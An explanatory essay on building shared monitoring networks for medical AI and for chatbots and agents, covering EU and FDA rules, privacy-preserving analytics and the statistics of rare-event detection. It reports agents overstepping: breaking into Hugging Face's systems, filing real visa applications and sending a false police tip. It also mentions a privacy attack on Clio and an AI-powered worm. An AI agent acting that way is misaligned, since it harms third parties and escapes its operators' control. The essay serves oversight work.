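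These duties would give a network some of what it needs, most importantly the logs. But keeping logs for six months is not long enough to study outcomes such as a missed lung cancer, and incident reports would rarely reveal a rise in misses that look ordinary. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and manufacturers report injuries under the EU's medical device rules instead.

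Article 72 also makes providers responsible for judging their own products, and it does not require providers or hospitals to join a shared network. Kotter and colleagues want an infrastructure to track AI use and possible harm. They also want performance figures from larger populations, partly to relieve the burden on individual users. A distributed network could supply both, and providers could use its results to help meet their duty under Article 72.

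The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

### What the FDA asked, and what followed

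Under *21 USC 360l*, reproduced by OpenJurist, the FDA can already order manufacturers to monitor certain devices after release, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. That power applies to manufacturers, but hospitals hold the records of patients' outcomes.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked for advice on monitoring AI devices. It acknowledged that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The FDA asked which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and what obstacles and incentives they have encountered. It was most interested in methods already working at scale. It stressed that it was not proposing new policy, and took comments until 1 December 2025.

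Hospitals and manufacturers both left the work of monitoring AI devices to others. Hospitals and medical groups agreed that the devices need monitoring, but told the FDA that manufacturers should do it because many hospitals lack the resources, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers argued that existing quality management rules were enough, RAPS reported in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association counted more than 1,240 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, most of them in the previous three years.

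A manufacturer usually cannot see what happened to the patients, and a hospital cannot see how the product performs elsewhere. A monitoring network would need both to contribute, but neither has offered to pay for one. The FDA's device centre included new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance in its priorities for 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* described those frameworks as yet to come, and the agency does not appear to have published them since. The FDA's work with ECRI to track AI devices in hospitals is also at an early stage.

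### Linking the regulators' own databases

Regulators could start with information they already hold. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined databases from 20 regulators as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices contain AI. The same product can have different names in different countries, and Britain's public database did not disclose device names. Approvals, harmful incidents and recalls were usually in separate databases, each with its own search system and vocabulary.

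To find AI products for their reviews, Ong and colleagues had to start with devices they already knew, look up those devices' product codes and screen everything else with similar codes. When they searched for harm, the reports varied so much in detail that even experienced reviewers could not clearly assess a product's safety.

They propose databases that can exchange information, follow a device from approval through everyday use and eventually form a worldwide system. The EU is already moving in this direction with Eudamed, which will link device registrations to clinical studies and safety reports.

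Linked databases would help a monitoring network confirm that hospitals in two countries use the same product, and warn both when one finds a fault. This would work best if the databases also listed software versions. But they would still contain mainly approvals and reports of individual problems. They would not include how many patients each system had assessed or how many cases it had missed, so regulators would need those counts from the hospitals.

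## Could the same approach cover chatbots and AI agents run by different companies?

AI companies keep the kind of log that most hospitals lack. Each company could act as a site, run the same program on its own conversations and return counts. But as of December 2026, no such network exists for chatbots or for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Individual companies have built much of what such a network would need, and outside researchers have queried several platforms' data without receiving the data itself. AI companies have only begun to share accounts of individual incidents with each other.

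### What companies have built so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, built an early tool for studying conversations in bulk without having staff read them. It works in four steps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024):

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The software groups conversations with similar summaries.
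3. It discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model describes each remaining group, and a further check removes any description that still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent into the right category. Real conversations may be harder to sort because the researchers generated the invented ones from a list of categories. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

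Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviours. When Anthropic searches for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes, which would hide small groups of abusers just as suppressing small counts hides rare harms in hospitals. For these searches, it also lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from its output.

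Google later built a system that does have a formal guarantee, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. Google uses it, for example, to learn what people record with its Recorder app. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. Inside a trusted execution environment, a small language model sorts the transcript by topic, and another program adds up the topics and applies differential privacy. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals, and outsiders can inspect the published code and records to confirm this.

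The guarantee covers only privacy. Outsiders can verify how much noise the system adds, but the public record does not specify which question the language model must answer. A monitoring network would need to specify that too, or a company could quietly substitute an easier question. The system also cannot stop people from uploading invented transcripts.

Clio and Google's system each cover one company, which chooses the questions, whereas the Christchurch Call pilots let outsiders ask questions. The Call brings together governments, online platforms and civil society groups to tackle extremist content. Its members struggled to agree on outside access to the platforms' algorithms because of concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets, according to the British government's web page *OpenMined*. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they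 would fund OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, to develop tools for such access.

LinkedIn then let researchers remotely query about 70 million rows of data on what its recommendation algorithm had shown people, according to OpenDP. The researchers sent queries through OpenMined's software, a second program applied differential privacy, and they received the results without the rows. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports a similar audit at the video platform Dailymotion, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions another collaboration with Twitter.

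The pilots involved several companies, but each used one platform's data, and they studied recommendation algorithms rather than chatbots. They also depended on the companies' consent. According to the Open Data Institute, much of researchers' access to platform data still depends on such consent.

### Sharing incidents instead of counts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Other developers soon found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). A routine query at every company might have found some of these incidents sooner.

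*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more cases. In the first, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In July, another test led a model to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this until late September.

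In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to such incidents with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits its operator had set. It also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the government.

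The Paris Call followed in November. Its signatories made general commitments to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about serious ones, including between AI companies. But the Call sets up no mechanism for this and only recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

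Other arrangements are at an earlier stage. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister has proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

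Legal duties to report have gaps too. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons of an incident with each other. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends closing both gaps, partly by making near misses reportable.

Better incident reports would help companies fix specific failures. But like doctors' reports of side effects, they don't show how common a behaviour is unless somebody also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

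### Why this is harder than in hospitals

Hospitals have standard codes for diagnoses, but there are no agreed codes for what happens in a conversation. If two companies each ran a tool like Clio, they would get different groups of conversations, and a coordinating centre could not add them together. The network would have to define each behaviour in advance and use a classifier, usually another language model, to detect it.

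A chatbot company also has to use that classifier to estimate outcomes, because it seldom learns whether its advice made somebody ill, whereas a hospital can eventually check a cleared scan against a pathology result. Testing the classifier may also depend on another model. When Anthropic tested its safety classifiers, it treated Claude's ratings of the conversations as the right answers. The classifiers and Claude agreed fairly well across groups of conversations (a correlation of 0.71), but they could share mistakes.

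Thousands of products may also run on one model. A developer sells the model to other businesses, which build it into customer service tools or coding agents. The developer may have the text of a conversation but not know what the product is for, while the business knows the product and may learn what happened next. The network counts a conversation twice if both report it, and misses it if each leaves the reporting to the other. Clio's published results leave out business customers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

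Businesses can also retrain a model for their own purposes. Oh and Bui cite research in which as few as ten training examples compromised a model's safety training. After retraining, the developer's version number would no longer describe the system people were using.

Users move between companies much more easily than patients move between hospitals. Somebody planning a fraud might ask one chatbot for a list of targets and another for the letters to send them, and neither conversation would necessarily look suspicious. Counts from the two companies would not connect the conversations. Nobody in the network could tell whether three flagged conversations came from three people or from one person who tried three chatbots.

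The companies are also rivals. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public. Secure aggregation can hide each company's number, but it works poorly with so few members. If two companies combine their counts, each can subtract its own from the total to learn the other's. With three companies, any two can work out the third's count by sharing their own. A combined total also wouldn't show whose product had the problem.

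Competition law makes companies more cautious still, because authorities may treat rivals sharing commercially sensitive information as illegal even if nobody discusses prices. Figures on how much customers use each product could count as sensitive. An independent coordinating centre could keep the figures confidential and publish only rates, after a delay. The companies would probably still want a regulator's approval first.

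Companies also have reason to worry about lawsuits. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A monthly count of confirmed failures would do the same. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and honestly.

### One real case in 1,100 flags

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else, which would be an excellent result in most tests. This is what it finds in 100 million conversations:

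| | Real cases | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the behaviour became twice as common, the classifier would raise 90 more flags, but a total of 100,000 flags already varies by about 300 by chance. The network would almost certainly miss the change if it counted only flags.

False flags would be a bigger problem when comparing companies. Anthropic found that its classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions about security and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. If another company's users played more such games, its false flag rate might be 0.12 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. That would add 20,000 false flags per 100 million conversations and make its chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

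A second classifier could check the first one's flags. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 81 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read. But two language models trained on similar text will probably misclassify many of the same conversations.

The problem largely disappears for common behaviours. If one conversation in 100 shows the behaviour, about 90 per cent of the same classifier's flags are correct.

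### What finding nothing can prove

If reviewers find no cases at all, they can still put a limit on how common the behaviour is. Suppose its true rate is p. The chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

no cases in n conversations → the rate is probably below 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence)

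A network therefore needs three million conversations without a case to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million conversations. If the classifier catches only 90 per cent of cases, the network needs about 3.3 million. Somebody would also have to read the 3,300 or so flagged conversations to confirm that they were all false alarms.

The conversations must be independent, but those in chatbot logs often are not. If three million conversations came from 1,000 automated accounts, each repeating one prompt, they would be closer to 1,000 independent cases than to three million. The limit would then be about three in 1,000.

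The same rule shows why it is hard to measure how many cases a classifier misses. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 conversations that it did not flag and find nothing. They can conclude that it misses the behaviour in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In 100 million conversations, it could still have missed up to 100,000 cases, a thousand times the number of real cases in the example.

### Why some of it is easier

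Computers record every word that goes into and comes out of a chatbot, so nobody has to convert doctors' notes into tables. The company running the model also knows which version produced each answer. Some business customers have contracts that forbid the company from keeping their data, but most of the log described earlier for hospitals already exists or would be easy to add.

Planted tests can fill the gap that random reading leaves. An auditor can write 500 conversations that show the behaviour, add them to a working copy of the logs and see how many the classifier catches. The classifier may catch a smaller share of real cases, since invented examples tend to be more obvious. The auditor can also send one fixed set of test prompts to every new version of a model, as a hospital can rerun an AI product on stored scans.

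The greatest advantage is that a chatbot company can often give a new version to a random half of its users first, whereas a hospital has to consider whether withholding an alert would harm patients. The two groups of users then differ only by chance, and the classifier should wrongly flag about the same number of conversations in each.

Suppose each half has a million conversations, and the update raises the rate of a behaviour from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The classifier would flag about 1,900 conversations with the old version and 2,800 with the new one. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 140, so the company would have strong evidence that the update caused the increase. Drug regulators hardly ever get evidence this clean from routine records. But this kind of test compares only versions of one company's product, because nobody assigns people to ChatGPT or Claude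 at random.

### A common query for AI agents

The network's first query could measure how often agents overstep as Anthropic's model did with the visa forms. The US agencies' definition of a control incident is a useful start, but reviewers would disagree about what counts as "significant". The network could narrow the definition to cases where an agent submits a form, sends a message, makes a payment or changes a file outside the systems its instructions covered. As in the agencies' definition, actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take would not count.

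For each run of an agent, the company would record:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Week and exact model version | To date any change |
| Type of product, and any retraining by the customer | To separate a customer's fault from the developer's |
| Tools available | To exclude agents that could not have overstepped |
| Random group, if there is one | To compare versions fairly |
| Classifier's result | To choose runs for review |
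| Reviewer's verdict | To remove false flags |

The query would then work like this:

1. The coordinating centre publishes the definition, the list of companies and one classifier, with its exact prompt.
2. Each company runs the classifier on its own logs.
3. An auditor plants 500 invented runs in which an agent oversteps, and leaves them out of the later totals.
4. Reviewers on the company's premises read 1,000 randomly chosen flags without knowing which model version produced them.
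5. For each version, the company returns the number of runs, flags, flags reviewed and flags confirmed, and the number of planted runs that the classifier caught.

The centre can estimate the true rate from these counts:

rate = (flags × share of reviewed flags confirmed) / (runs × share of planted runs caught)

Suppose a company has ten million runs in a month, and agents overstep in one run in 10,000. The same classifier as before flags about 10,900 runs, and reviewers confirm about 83 of the 1,000 they read. If the classifier catches 90 per cent of the planted runs, the estimated rate is one in 10,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. If the true rate doubled, reviewers would confirm about 153 of 1,000, which is clearly more than 83. Human review is needed to see the change this clearly, because the number of flags would rise by only 8 per cent.

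At a rate of one run in a million, reviewers would find one real case on average in the same 1,000 reviews, and would have to read all of the flags, about 10,000, to find nine.

| Claim | Could the query support it? |
|---|---|
| Overstepping doubled after an update | Yes, at rates near one in 10,000, and best if the company randomised the release |
| The problem occurs at several companies | Yes, if reviewers confirm cases at each |
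| Fewer than one run in a million oversteps | Only if reviewers read every flag from more than three million independent runs and found nothing |
| One company's agents are safer than another's | Not by itself, because customers, tasks and tools differ |
| Overstepping harmed somebody | No, because the log shows what the agent did and not what followed |
| Agents in general rarely overstep | No, because many run outside these companies |

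The last serious limit is that anybody can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company keeps a log. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The worm would not appear in the logs of a network of the largest AI companies, although its victims might report the damage.

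Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. At Clio's 2024 price per conversation, classifying ten million runs would cost about $5,000, though agents' logs would cost more because they are longer. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews would take one person about a month. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could organise a pilot, but the companies would then be checking their own products. It would be better if the companies supplied the logs and the reviewers' workspace, and an independent body chose the question, employed the reviewers and published the results.
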